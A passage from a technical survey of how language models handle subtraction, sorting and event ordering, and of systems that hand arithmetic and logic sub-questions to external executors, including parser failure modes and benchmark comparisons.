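| Hundreds | 0 − 5 − 1 = −6 | 4 | 1 |
| Thousands | 2 − 4 − 1 = −3 | 7 | 1 |
| Ten-thousands | 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 | none | 0 |

The answer to 12,003 − 4,567 is 7,436. A person works it out from right to left, but a language model normally writes it from left to right, starting with the 7. The first digit can depend on the last ones. For example, 12,003 − 4,003 is 8,000, while 12,003 − 4,004 is 7,999, so raising the final digit of the second number by one changes every digit of the answer. A model that answers immediately has to work out every borrow before it writes the first digit.

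The model also has to line up the columns. *Watermark Claims Under Test* measured token counts for two Claude models and found them consistent with grouping digits in threes from the left. Grouped this way, 12003 becomes "120" and "03", and 4567 becomes "456" and "7". The first tokens then stand for 120 hundreds and 456 tens, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The model has to work out each digit's place value from the length of the number.

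Better information about place value helps. Ni describes Abacus Embeddings, which mark each digit with its position in its number. With them, models trained on arithmetic with 20-digit numbers could handle 100-digit numbers. But developers have to build such markers in when they first train a model, so the markers are of little use for existing models.

The best-documented subtraction error occurs when the answer is negative, even if the numbers are short and no borrowing is needed. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight pretrained models, which had learned to predict text but had no further training in following instructions. The problems had the form a − b, with a larger than b in half of them and smaller in the other half. Qwen3-8B, tested only on single-digit numbers, scored almost 100 percent on addition but about 57 percent on subtraction.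 Its subtraction was nearly perfect when the answer was positive, but its score fell below 5 percent when the answer was negative.

Often the model got the size right but left out the minus sign, writing 5 for 3 − 8. On problems with negative answers, OLMo-2-13B scored 3.7 percent, or 95.6 percent when the sign was ignored. Qwen3-8B rose only to 36.9 percent when the sign was ignored, so it also made other mistakes. After five worked examples, it got the size right 96.4 percent of the time but still left out nearly all the signs. The same happened when Jobanputra and colleagues wrote the problems as −b + a, so the difficulty lies in producing a negative answer, not in the subtraction symbol.

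Jobanputra and colleagues could read the correct sign from the last layer at least 99 percent of the time in the three models they probed. Training made a large difference, as it did with the cross-notation pairs. The instruction-trained versions of the eight models scored between 88 and 100 percent on the negative answers. People mostly use models with this training, so the sign error now matters less in practice than its scale in pretrained models suggests. It is also harmless when a question asks for the number of years between two events, because only the size of the difference matters.

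### How models add and subtract internally

When a transformer adds small numbers, it seems to use a method that no school teaches. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the internal state for a number *a* contains a part that grows with *a*, along with pairs of values

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

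for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair works like the hand of a dial with T marks. Since the hand goes round while the first part rises, Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a helix.

Adding on such dials means turning the hand. For 27 + 15, the hand of the ten-mark dial starts at 7 and moves 5 places, past 10, to 2, the last digit of 42. On the hundred-mark dial, the hand moves from 27 to 42. In GPT-J, an older open model, a few attention heads carry the two numbers to the end of the prompt. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into an answer. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) also found attention heads that pick out the numbers, and others that pick out words and symbols such as "plus" or "−".

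Neighbouring numbers on the hundred-mark dial are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slightly wrong angle could point to the wrong number. This may be one reason GPT-J got only 80.5 percent of these sums right, although Kantamneni and Tegmark did not trace its mistakes to particular angles. They found that Llama3.1-8B represents numbers in the same way, but it got 98 percent right.

There is less evidence about subtraction. Kantamneni and Tegmark took problems of the form a − 23 and replaced the internal state for *a* with its best helix approximation. This preserved about 95 percent of the original state's influence on the answer, compared with 86 percent for addition. The model therefore seems to use the helix in subtraction too, but the paper's step-by-step account covers only addition. Because *a* was always at least 23, no answer was negative, so the experiment cannot explain the missing minus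 signs.

Not everyone accepts the account of addition either. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied the same three models, argue that language models do arithmetic with many rules of thumb, each held in particular neurons, rather than one general method. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) found a simple mechanism for comparing numbers in an early OpenAI model, which was asked to name a year later than a given one. Attention heads picked out the last two digits of the given year, and late MLPs then made every larger pair of digits more likely.

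### Sorting as comparing and copying

Sorting requires many comparisons, and the output is right only if every pair of items is in order. A list of 20 items has 190 pairs. If a model put each item and its neighbour in the right order 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would sort 20 items correctly 83 percent of the time and 256 items only 8 percent of the time.

The model also has to write out each item exactly once. An executor doesn't have this problem, because it rearranges a list already in memory.

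Herbold (2025), in *SortBench*, tested both skills on lists of 2 to 256 numbers or words. The score for order is

1 − (UP + UN) / 2,

where UP is the share of all pairs in the output that are in the wrong order, and UN is the same share for neighbouring items. The score for copying is

1 − (I⁺ + I⁻) / 2,

where I⁺ and I⁻ are the numbers of added and missing items, divided by the length of the original list. The total score is the average of the two, multiplied by a mark for correct output format.

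These scores are lenient. If a model sorts 5, 3, 9, 1 into 1, 5, 9, its order score is 1, its copying score is 0.875, and its total is 0.94. But taking the second-smallest value from that list would give 5 instead of 3. The averages below therefore hide many lists that would be useless for further calculation.

| Model | Order | Copying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.990 | 0.965 | 0.977 |
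| GPT-4o | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.914 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.919 | 0.823 | 0.842 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.962 | 0.891 | 0.819 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.944 | 0.875 | 0.795 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.915 | 0.716 | 0.704 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.887 | 0.677 | 0.524 |

All seven models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, scored lower on copying the items than on putting them in order. The gap was clearest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a perfect score for order but only 0.913 for copying on lists that were already sorted or contained every item twice. Llama 3.1 often dropped the minus signs from negative numbers, which changes both the numbers and their correct positions.

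One task asked for number words in alphabetical order, so that "one", "two", "three" should become "one", "three", "two". The reasoning model o3-mini, the best overall, often converted the words to numbers and sorted those correctly instead. The models without reasoning did not make this mistake. An executor would sort by spelling or by value, whichever the model specified, so the model would still have to choose the right one.

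DeepSeek-R1 reasoned too much. It sometimes copied the list repeatedly while checking it, which gave it more chances to lose an item. In other cases it searched for a formula behind the numbers, or ended with an explanation of how sorting works. Herbold found that its longest chains of thought came before the outputs that were unreadable as lists.

### Putting events in order

To sort events by date, a model also has to recall the dates. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, removed most of this difficulty by first asking GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and keeping only those it dated correctly. They then gave it shuffled lists of twentieth-century events, with 20 trials for each list length.

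| Events | Lists in exactly the right order |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 put most of the events in the right order. For lists of ten events, Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.88, so about 94 percent of the pairs were right. But a few swaps were enough to make nine out of ten lists wrong. Such errors would rarely affect the answer to which of two events came first, but finding the third event in a sequence requires the exact order.

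When ordering US presidents, GPT-4.1 also altered the list. In 200 trials with 2 to 43 names, it left out at least one name in 42 trials and added presidents who were not on the list in 64. It added names mostly to the longest lists, often recent presidents such as Obama and Biden. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman suggest that the model was relying on the complete list it had learned in training. Its ordering improved again as the lists approached full length, which fits that explanation.

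Reasoning removed these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort correctly ordered every list of presidents, up to all 43 names. Dai and Fan found no such general benefit for counting identical letters, which, unlike presidents, can't be told apart.

GPT-4.1 did worst when it had to choose the presidents as well as order them. When asked for those whose first names begin with A, B or C, it chose the wrong set in 98 of 100 trials, often because it went by surname. It never found the right set of presidents born in Ohio or Virginia, and every time it included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore, who were born in neither state. These errors came from choosing the presidents rather than sorting them. GPT-5 at medium or high effort made no mistakes in either step.

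### The price of longer reasoning

Newer models still make basic errors when the numbers are long. Ni tested three model families from late 2025 and early 2026 on Number Cookbook, a set of 44 kinds of problem, including arithmetic, comparing numbers and converting between notations. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Model | Ordinary lengths | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
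| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4 | 85.0 |

On the longer problems, GPT-5.4 got 65 percent of the individual digits right but only 40 percent of the whole answers. Many of its wrong answers must therefore have been partly right, but they are still useless to a later step that needs the exact number.

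High reasoning made Gemini 3 considerably better with longer numbers but worse with ordinary ones, where its error rate rose from 7.5 to 13.6 percent. Average token use per problem also rose about 21-fold, from 293 to 6,247. For longer numbers, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points on tasks that Ni classes as procedure and by 9 points on those classed as representation. One would expect this if written steps mainly help a model keep track of carries, borrows and columns.

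Ni's survey is unfinished in places. Elsewhere it lists reasoning as costing about 18 times as much, and one of its references still includes a note to verify the authors. The combined scores also don't show how well a model does at subtraction or comparison alone.

Good results on isolated problems did not carry over to longer inputs either. In another test, NumericBench, GPT-5.4 scored 98 percent on questions about lists of 100 numbers, although it had done worst on Number Cookbook. On the same questions, Gemini 3 scored between 66 and 69 percent, depending on the reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34 percent.

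## How a parser routes a sub-question to the executor

An executor can subtract 48,341 from 55,893 without error, but only if it receives both numbers and the instruction to subtract in a form it can run. Researchers have tried several ways of getting a language model to produce such a request. In an early design, the model picks a calculation from a fixed list. In later ones, it writes the request as text, which a parser then has to read.

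### Picking a calculation from a list

*Giving BERT a Calculator* (Andor, He and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built on BERT, a Google model that turns text into embeddings but does not write text. Simple rules first find every number in the passage. The model then scores the calculations that the system's operations allow on those numbers, and a program runs the highest-scoring one.

In one of their examples, the question is how many more Chinese than European nationals live in Bangkok. The passage lists 55,893 Chinese nationals and 48,341 Europeans, along with figures for several other groups. The model gives its highest score to Diff(55893, 48341), and the program returns 7,552.

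To score a subtraction, the model takes its internal vectors for the two numbers, hᵢ and hⱼ, and feeds them to a small MLP together with their element-by-element product:

h = MLP(hᵢ, hⱼ, hᵢ ∘ hⱼ).

The score ρ is a weighted sum of the entries of h, and each operation has its own weights. The system turns the scores of all candidates d into probabilities with

P(d) = exp ρ(d) / Σ exp ρ(d′).

The vectors reflect the question and the words around each number, so the model can connect "from Europe" in the passage with "European nationals" in the question.

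This design needs no parser, because the arguments are positions in the passage. The model can choose the wrong number, but it cannot misspell one or make one up. It also chooses the two numbers together, whereas an earlier system labelled each number separately as plus, minus or unused. On the Bangkok question, that system labelled 55,893 as minus and no other number as plus, so it answered that there were −55,893 more Chinese nationals.

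The model can only answer questions that its list of operations covers. The list contains addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, 100 − x, and the sum of three numbers. The model can also copy one or two stretches of text, answer yes, no or unknown, or pick a digit from 0 to 9. A model that always chose correctly from these options would still get only 93 percent of DROP's development questions exactly right. Adding 100 − x alone raised that maximum from 80 to 89 percent.

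Of the operations that DROP tests most, this system hands off only addition and subtraction. It has no operation for counting or finding a maximum. When asked how many field goals a player named Stover kicked, the model does the counting itself and picks 4 from the ten digits. When asked whether Bangkok has more Japanese or Chinese nationals, it also does the comparison itself and copies "Japanese" from the question or passage.

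Adding an operation is easy, though. Andor and colleagues also tested their model on 562 short school problems, about half of which require multiplication or division. Accuracy rose from 48.6 to 74.0 percent when they added those two operations, and to 83.2 percent when they also trained the model on DROP.

DROP's training questions come with answers but not the calculations behind them. Andor and colleagues therefore searched the list for every calculation that gives the right answer, and trained the model to favour any of them. Among the questions with at least one such calculation, 36 percent had two or more. An answer of 1 could come from 2003 − 2002, or from any other two numbers in the passage that differ by 1. By the end of training, the model usually put nearly all its probability on one calculation, which could still be the wrong one.

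An operation with a familiar name need not run as a program at all. Zhou, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *OPERA*, gave their model eleven operations, including COUNT, MAX and ARGMAX, which returns the name attached to the largest value. The model estimates a probability pᵢ for each operation from the question. It carries out each one as a separate attention step with its own weights, which produces a vector mᵢ, and then mixes the results:

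h = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + p₁₁m₁₁.

Later layers turn h into an answer. For a counting question, they output one of the digits 0 to 9. These digits cover 97 percent of the counting questions, according to earlier work that Zhou and colleagues cite. The COUNT step does not add 1 for each item.

Zhou and colleagues chose a network that mixes possible operations because a small error in an exact request can make the whole answer wrong. If a model gives a 55 percent probability that a question asks for a maximum and a 45 percent probability that it asks for a minimum, the mixture keeps some of each, whereas an executor can run only one. But the network's MAX step is not guaranteed to find the maximum, which is why an executor is used.

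### A sub-question and its destination

In Text Modular Networks, which Khot and colleagues introduced in September 2020, a language model called the next-question generator writes each sub-question and also names the module that should answer it. Let *c* be the original question, *p* the passage, *qᵢ* the i-th sub-question, *aᵢ* its answer and *tᵢ* the chosen module. With D for the generator and A for the answering modules, the system alternates between two steps:

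(tᵢ, qᵢ) = D(c, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁)

aᵢ = A_tᵢ(qᵢ, p).

It stops when D writes an end marker, and the last answer becomes the final answer.

In the code that Khot and colleagues released, the generator chooses where to send each sub-question by writing a prefix in front of it, and the code only has to read that prefix. When asked what percentage of jobs were not in wholesale, the generator first writes "(squad) What percent of jobs are in wholesale?" This goes to a separate reading model trained on the SQuAD question set, which answers 12.4. The generator then writes "(math) not(12.4)", and the executor returns 87.6.

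The executor's three operations take these forms.

| Request | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `diff(X, Y, Z)` | Absolute difference between X and Y, in the unit Z (days, months or years) if there is one | `diff(8 January 1706, 25 December 1705, days)` gives 14 |
| `not(X)` | 100 − X | `not(12.4)` gives 87.6 |
| `if_then(X < Y, Z, W)`, also with > or ≠ | Z if the condition is true, otherwise W | `if_then(1876 ≠ 1996, no, yes)` gives "no" |

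The order of arguments does not matter for `diff`, which returns an absolute difference, but it does for `if_then`. In the table's example, which checks whether two magazines both began in 1996, swapping "no" and "yes" would reverse the answer.

The generator's input contains the question and the earlier answers but not the passage, which may be one reason it often writes sensible sub-questions that the reading model cannot answer. Khot and colleagues deal with this by sampling several sub-questions at each step and searching among the resulting chains. When they kept only the most likely sub-question at each step, F1 on their DROP questions fell from 87.9 to 60.2. They attribute the fall mainly to good sub-questions that the intended module could not answer, though a different wording or split would have worked.

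To train the generator, they worked backwards from the final answers, as Andor and colleagues had done. For a question about a difference, they looked for pairs of numbers or dates in the passage whose difference was the answer. A second language model then wrote questions whose answers were those values. For the executor, they listed every possible request and kept the ones that gave the right output. This procedure found a complete chain for about half of the training questions, and the generator had to generalise to the rest.

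### The loop in Successive Prompting

Dua and colleagues kept the alternation between asking and answering but dropped the destination prefix, so the parser's success or failure decides where each sub-question goes. In pseudocode, the loop is roughly this:

```
steps = empty list
repeat:
    output = model(passage, question, steps)
    if output starts with the stop phrase:
        return the final answer that follows it
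    if the parser finds an operation and arguments in output:
        answer = executor(operation, arguments)
    else:
        answer = model(passage, output)
    add (output, answer) to steps
```

The stop phrase is "There are no more questions left to ask", and the model writes the final answer after it. Dua and colleagues also built a version with a smaller model that they trained further for the task. This version uses a short end marker instead and stops after at most ten steps.

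In the version without further training, both calls to the model include worked examples from a collection of solved questions. When the model writes a sub-question, the system looks for examples that are at the same step and whose original question resembles the current one. When the model answers a sub-question, the system looks for examples that resemble that sub-question, so a question about populations can supply an example for one about football if the two share a similar step.

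The first call includes all the earlier sub-questions and answers, while the second includes only the passage and the current sub-question. That is enough for "Who kicked the 42-yard field goal?", because the answer is stated in the passage, but it is a problem when the sub-question depends on something the system worked out earlier.

### Ten operations in words and symbols

Dua and colleagues write arithmetic sub-questions in ordinary English when a language model does the arithmetic and in symbols when an executor does it. For example, "What is the largest value in: 2 and 3?" becomes `top(1, 2;3)`, where the 1 means the largest value rather than the second or third largest. The field-goal question that opened this report used the English form, which is easier to follow but harder to parse.

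They generated training questions for ten operations.

| Operation | Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| COUNT | `count(Walsall; Oxford United; Portsmouth)` | 3 |
| TOP(k), the k-th largest | `top(1, 2;3)` | 3 |
| BOTTOM(k), the k-th smallest | `bottom(1, 5,666; 14,074; 18,246; …)` | 5,666 |
| SUM | `sum(5666; 33861; 34669)` | 74,196 |
| DIFFERENCE | `diff(34669; 10037)` | 24,632 |
| COMPARISON | `if_then(34,669 > 33,861; SF 2nd Leg; QFR)` | SF 2nd Leg |
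| GATHER | `gather(2;3)` | 2 and 3 |
| FILTER | A question in English about which of three named clubs had an attendance under 20,000 | Sheffield Wednesday |
| NEGATION | No worked example | |
| INTERSECTION | No worked example | |

(SF and QFR are rounds of a football cup.) GATHER collects several results without doing arithmetic, for questions that ask for more than one number. NEGATION presumably corresponds to the `not(X)` of Khot and colleagues. FILTER appears only in English, which is consistent with the attendance figures it needs being in the passage.

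A model trained without examples of this notation is unlikely to write it reliably, and people would need a long time to write enough examples by hand. Dua and colleagues wrote out the steps for 300 DROP questions and generated the other examples from tables in English Wikipedia. One of these tables lists a club's cup matches, with columns for the round, date, opponent, venue and attendance. Templates turn each row into a sentence, and the sentences form a passage. Other templates turn a column heading into a simple question, such as "What are all the opponents?", or combine several columns into a harder question.

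This produced 141,330 complex questions. The largest group has 18,754 sums, and the smallest has 1,506 questions that gather several counts. Another 6,328 questions combine counting with sorting. Splitting the questions into steps gave about 525,000 examples of what to ask next and 257,000 examples of how to answer.

When training the smaller model, Dua and colleagues also showed it up to three wrong alternatives at each step. This training made the model more likely to produce sub-questions that lead to the correct intermediate answer, and less likely to produce ones that don't. It therefore targeted the sub-questions directly, as well as the final answer.

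### Which venue had the most opponents?

The question of which venue, home (H) or away (A), had the most opponents takes seven sub-questions.

| Step | Sub-question | Answered by | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What are all the venues? | Language model | A; H |
| 2 | What are opponents when venue was A? | Language model | Walsall; Oxford United; Portsmouth |
| 3 | `count(Walsall; Oxford United; Portsmouth)` | Executor | 3 |
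| 4 | What are opponents when venue was H? | Language model | Liverpool; Sheffield Wed. |
| 5 | `count(Liverpool; Sheffield Wed.)` | Executor | 2 |
| 6 | `top(1, 2;3)` | Executor | 3 |
| 7 | Which venue has 3 opponents? | Language model | A |

The executor runs three times. The language model runs twelve times: seven times to write the sub-questions, four times to answer the reading ones, and once to stop and give the final answer. The model also copies every value that passes from one step to another. For step 3 it rewrites the three clubs from step 2, and for step 6 it brings together two counts from different parts of the chain.

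Step 7 is the weak point. The executor's answer to step 6 is the number 3, without the venue. To find the venue, the model receives the passage and the question "Which venue has 3 opponents?", but not the counts from steps 3 and 5. No sentence in the passage gives the number of opponents at a venue, so the model itself has to repeat the counting that the executor was supposed to take over.

A different operation, `if_then(3 > 2; A; H)`, would avoid this by returning the venue directly. Dua and colleagues use that form for a similar question about two rounds of the cup. With more than two candidates, an exact version of ARGMAX could take pairs such as A: 3 and H: 2 and return the name paired with the largest number. An implementer could also include the earlier steps in the answering prompt, but the model would then have to find the right count among them.

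### What the parser has to settle

Dua and colleagues describe the parser only briefly, but their examples show the general notation, which puts the operation's name first and then the arguments in brackets. Anyone building such a parser has to choose the remaining rules, and some of those choices change the answer.

One of the examples asks for the second-highest attendance with `top(2, 5,666;10,037;14,074;34,669;33,861`. The first comma separates the 2 from the list, and the others are thousands separators. A parser that splits at every comma would read 5,666 as two numbers, 5 and 666. To read the list correctly, the parser has to split once at the first comma, then at the semicolons, and then remove the remaining commas. The closing bracket is also missing, as it is in several of the printed examples, so only a lenient parser would run the request.

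Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, used a format that avoids some of these problems. People wrote the sub-questions, and a request consisted of an operation followed by answers to earlier sub-questions, separated by exclamation marks, with a "#" marking each answer. If a request refers to an earlier answer instead of repeating it, the model cannot leave Liverpool out of a list while copying it, though it can still refer to the wrong answer.

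Field goals in the examples of Dua and colleagues have lengths such as "42-yard". The executor needs the number 42 to compare them, but the next sub-question asks who kicked the "42-yard" field goal, so the parser should keep the original text next to the number. In a subtraction example, the executor returns 11-yard as the difference between 39-yard and 28-yard, and the language model removes the unit to give 11 as the final answer. If the units differ, an implementer could have the program convert yards to feet or refuse the request, but it should not subtract the numbers as if the units were the same.

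A passage may report one touchdown pass of 22 yards and another of eight, and a model that copies these values unchanged will write `max(22;eight)`. If the program compares the arguments as numbers, it must convert "eight" first or it will fail. If it compares them as text, it will run without an error and return "eight", because computers normally sort letters after digits. Comparing numbers as text also ranks "9" above "12".

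Khot and colleagues' executor can subtract dates, but a difference in years has more than one meaning. Only 14 days pass between 25 December 1705 and 8 January 1706, so a program that counts complete years returns 0, while one that subtracts the calendar years returns 1. Historians also write ranges such as 1683-99, which this executor could not handle. A general-purpose calculator would do worse, because it would treat the hyphen as a minus sign and return 1,584.

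**Duplicates and ties.** Two 33-yard field goals count as two kicks, but two matches against Walsall involve only one opponent. The executor cannot know which is meant from the list alone. One example from Dua and colleagues asks for the third-smallest value in this list:

5,666; 14,074; 18,246; 14,074; 34,669; 33,861.

The third item in sorted order is 14,074, because that number appears twice, but the printed answer is 18,246, the third *distinct* value. The repetition is a copying error. One of the two figures is 10,037 in the original table, where the third-lowest attendance is 14,074. A single printed example is weak evidence of how the code behaves, but it shows that both readings of "third smallest" are plausible.

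Ties cause a similar problem in the venue question. If both venues had three opponents, `top(1, 3;3)` would return 3, and "Which venue has 3 opponents?" would have two correct answers. The alternative, `if_then(3 > 3; A; H)`, would return H without indicating a tie.

### Training a model to extract the arguments

Hand-written parsing rules work as long as the model follows the notation. People, however, express the same subtraction in many ways, such as "three minus 1" or "I had three balls and lost one". In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to turn ordinary wording into an operation and its arguments. In the MRKL (Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language) design, a neural network called the router sends each input to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database, or to a general language model if none of them fits.

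In the tests by Karpas and colleagues, the calculator does all the arithmetic, so every wrong answer means the model specified the wrong operation or argument. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from their company, AI21 Labs, and left its weights unchanged. They trained only ten additional input vectors, which act like a short prompt. The test problems came from templates, and none of them appeared in training.

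| Training problems | Test problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One-digit additions | Nine-digit additions | 100% |
| One-digit multiplications | Nine-digit multiplications | 100% |
| Numbers as words | Numbers as digits | 98.7% |
| Numbers as digits | Numbers as words | 15.6% |
| "How much is x plus y?" | "The sum of x and y is" | 99.3% |
| "How much is x minus y?" | "The difference between x and y is" | 86.3% |
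| "How much is x over y?" | "The ratio of x and y is" | 72.7% |

Longer numbers caused almost no difficulty. The only score below 100 percent for any length was 98 percent, for multiplying six-digit numbers. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that had to do the arithmetic itself, got 80 percent of three-digit additions right and 9 percent of five-digit ones. A model extracting an argument only has to copy its digits in order, without working out any carries.

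Number words were much harder than digits for a model trained only on digits, because it had to convert "twenty seven" to 27 instead of copying the number. After training on words, the model handled both forms, so for this problem the choice of training examples mattered more than the design of the parser.

The model also handled most new wordings well, scoring at least 99 percent on the three other question forms, which begin with "What is". It was less reliable on the unfinished statements in the last rows of the table, where the division result varied so much between training runs that at least one run must have gone badly. All these wordings name the operation fairly directly. Karpas and colleagues mention sentences like "I dropped one ball" as the difficult case but don't test any, so the near-perfect scores apply to a narrow range of language.

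Training made a large difference even within that range. With ten worked examples in the prompt instead of training, the same model still got every nine-digit addition right when the numbers were in digits. But it scored only 22 percent on "The sum of x and y is" and got no nine-digit additions right when the numbers were in words.

Problems with two operations showed another limit. A model trained only on single operations usually extracted both operations when they came one after the other, and it was right every time on "A plus B minus C". But it was right only 1 percent of the time on "What is the sum of A and the product of B and C?" Training on about half of the 29 two-operation patterns improved accuracy on the other half. Accuracy was then above 90 percent on 22 of the patterns, but only 29 percent on "Sum A and B and multiply by C".

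Successive Prompting mostly avoids nested requests like these. It would put the product in one request and the sum in the next, so each request contains one operation. But the model then has to copy the result of the first request correctly into the second.

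## What happens when parsing fails

In Successive Prompting, the parser looks for an operation's name followed by arguments in brackets. If the model writes "How much longer was the 42-yard kick than the 33-yard kick?" instead of `diff(42; 33)`, the parser finds no operation, and the system returns the sub-question to the language model. No error message appears, and the model does the subtraction itself, which the hand-off was meant to prevent.

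A hand-off can also fail after the parser has recognised an operation.

| Failure | Example | What the system can detect |
|---|---|---|
| No operation recognised | "How much longer was the 42-yard kick than the 33-yard kick?" | Nothing, because a reading question looks the same to the parser |
| Malformed request | `diff(42; 33` | The missing bracket |
| Valid request that cannot run | `diff(42; x)`, when no earlier step has given x a value | An error from the executor |

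A more lenient parser could add the missing bracket, but it could not supply a value for x. Some requests also run without error but compute the wrong thing, such as `diff(42; 24)` when the second kick was 33 yards. Checking for errors does not catch this kind of mistake, called a *misspecification*.

When a request fails, the system can let the language model answer, prompt it for another request, or decline to answer. Developers can also prevent some failures by restricting what the model can write.

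### Letting the model answer

The fallback that Dua and colleagues use takes one model call and always produces an answer. But the model receives only the passage and the sub-question, so after a malformed request it may have to work from a fragment like `diff(42; 33`.

The fallback also brings back the arithmetic errors that the executor was there to remove. In one of their examples, the sub-question is "What is the difference between 100 and 1176?" and the answer is 1111. An executor would have returned 1,076, so the language model must have done the subtraction. (It was the wrong subtraction anyway. The original question asks how many of 2,234 personnel were not civil servants, and 1,176 of them were.)

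*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar fallback for logic problems. A language model translates the whole problem into a formal notation, and a program such as a theorem prover works out what follows. If the translation contains a grammar error, the model answers by chain of thought instead. The paper reports how many translations ran and how many of those gave the right answer, so a reader can work out how much the program and the fallback each contributed.

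### A formula for the gain

Let *c* be the share of questions for which the parser and executor return a result, and *s* the accuracy on those questions. Let *f* be the accuracy of the fallback on the rest. The whole system then scores

cs + (1 − c)f.

Now let *m* be the accuracy that the model would have had by itself on the questions that the executor answered. If the model does as well as the fallback on the remaining questions, then without an executor it scores

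cm + (1 − c)f.

Subtracting the second score from the first gives the gain from the executor:

c(s − m).

A more accurate fallback raises the system's score and the score of the model alone by the same amount, so it does not change the difference between them.

The following numbers are illustrative, with c = 0.9, m = 0.85 and f = 0.6.

| Accuracy on executed requests (s) | System with executor | Model alone | Gain in points |
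|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 93.3% | 82.5% | +10.8 |
| 0.84 | 81.6% | 82.5% | −0.9 |
| 0.80 | 78.0% | 82.5% | −4.5 |

In the middle row, the executor is right on 84 percent of the questions it answered, while the model alone would have been right on 85 percent of those same questions. The model's overall average is only 82.5 percent because it includes the questions that the parser could not handle, which are harder in this example. Comparing that average with the executor's 84 percent makes the executor route look better than it is.

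The formula holds whatever causes the errors on the executor's route, but it assumes that each question takes a single route. In a chain like those of Successive Prompting, it therefore applies to each sub-question, not to the final answer. If the fallback is worse than the model alone, perhaps because it receives a broken request, the gain is smaller by (1 − c) times the difference.

### Requests that run and requests that are right

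Pan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on five sets of problems. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter contain computer-generated deductions, LogicalDeduction problems involve working out the order of objects in a row, FOLIO contains problems written by experts, and AR-LSAT comes from the US law school admission test. All figures are percentages from runs in which failed translations were not rewritten.

| Problems | Translations that ran (c) | Correct among those (s) | Whole system | Chain of thought alone |
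|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 100.0 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 98.8 |
| ProofWriter | 99.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 68.1 |
| LogicalDeduction | 100.0 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 75.3 |
| FOLIO | 79.9 | 80.4 | 78.9 | 70.6 |
| AR-LSAT | 32.6 | 60.0 | 43.0 | 35.1 |

On PrOntoQA, every translation ran, so the system never used the fallback, but it still did almost 16 points worse than GPT-4 alone.

On AR-LSAT, only 32.6 percent of the translations ran, and the executor answered 60.0 percent of those problems correctly. This contributed about 19.6 points to the score of 43.0, so more than half of the system's correct answers came from the fallback. The executor still accounts for the improvement over chain of thought. If the fallback gave the same answers as chain of thought alone, GPT-4 by itself would have been right on about 36 percent of the problems that ran, compared with 60 percent for the executor.

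The *executable rate*, the share of requests that run, can also be a poor guide to choosing an executor. *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs* (Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi, 2024) compared three logic programs without any fallback. When GPT-4o translated ProofWriter problems for the program Pyke, 99.8 percent of the translations ran, but only 79.2 percent of the answers were right. For the theorem prover Prover9, 97.3 percent of the translations ran and 95.7 percent of the answers were right.

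In *Prove What You Can* (2026), Canoğlu and Qara reran Logic-LM with five newer models, most of them small and cheap, such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept the fallback and switched off rewriting. The original prompts caused new parsing failures because recent models often solved the problem directly or added explanations that Logic-LM's parser could not read, so Canoğlu and Qara told the models to output only the required parts. The table shows the five models' average accuracy. ProverQA is a set of problems that take six to nine steps.

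| Problems | Logic-LM | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| ProverQA | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| FOLIO | 83.1 | 80.9 |
| PrOntoQA | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| ProofWriter | 81.6 | 87.0 |

The executor still helped on the two harder sets, but the models did better without it on the easier ones. On ProofWriter, c(s − m) was −5.4 points. Since c cannot exceed 1, the executed translations were at least 5.4 points less accurate than the models' own reasoning on the same problems, assuming the fallback was as good as the chain of thought in the comparison.

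The choice of executor probably explains part of this loss. Logic-LM uses Pyke for ProofWriter, the same executor used in the weaker of the two GPT-4o results above. Canoğlu and Qara tested another system with the same five models. It translated whole problems for Prover9 and averaged 97.2 percent, although its prompts also differed.

Their own method reverses the usual order. The language model answers first, and the prover can change that answer only if it was "uncertain", so a bad translation has fewer chances to introduce an error. Across all the tests, the prover changed 378 answers, correcting 326 and spoiling 19. The method averaged 88.4 percent on FOLIO and 78.8 percent on ProverQA, ahead of Logic-LM on both.

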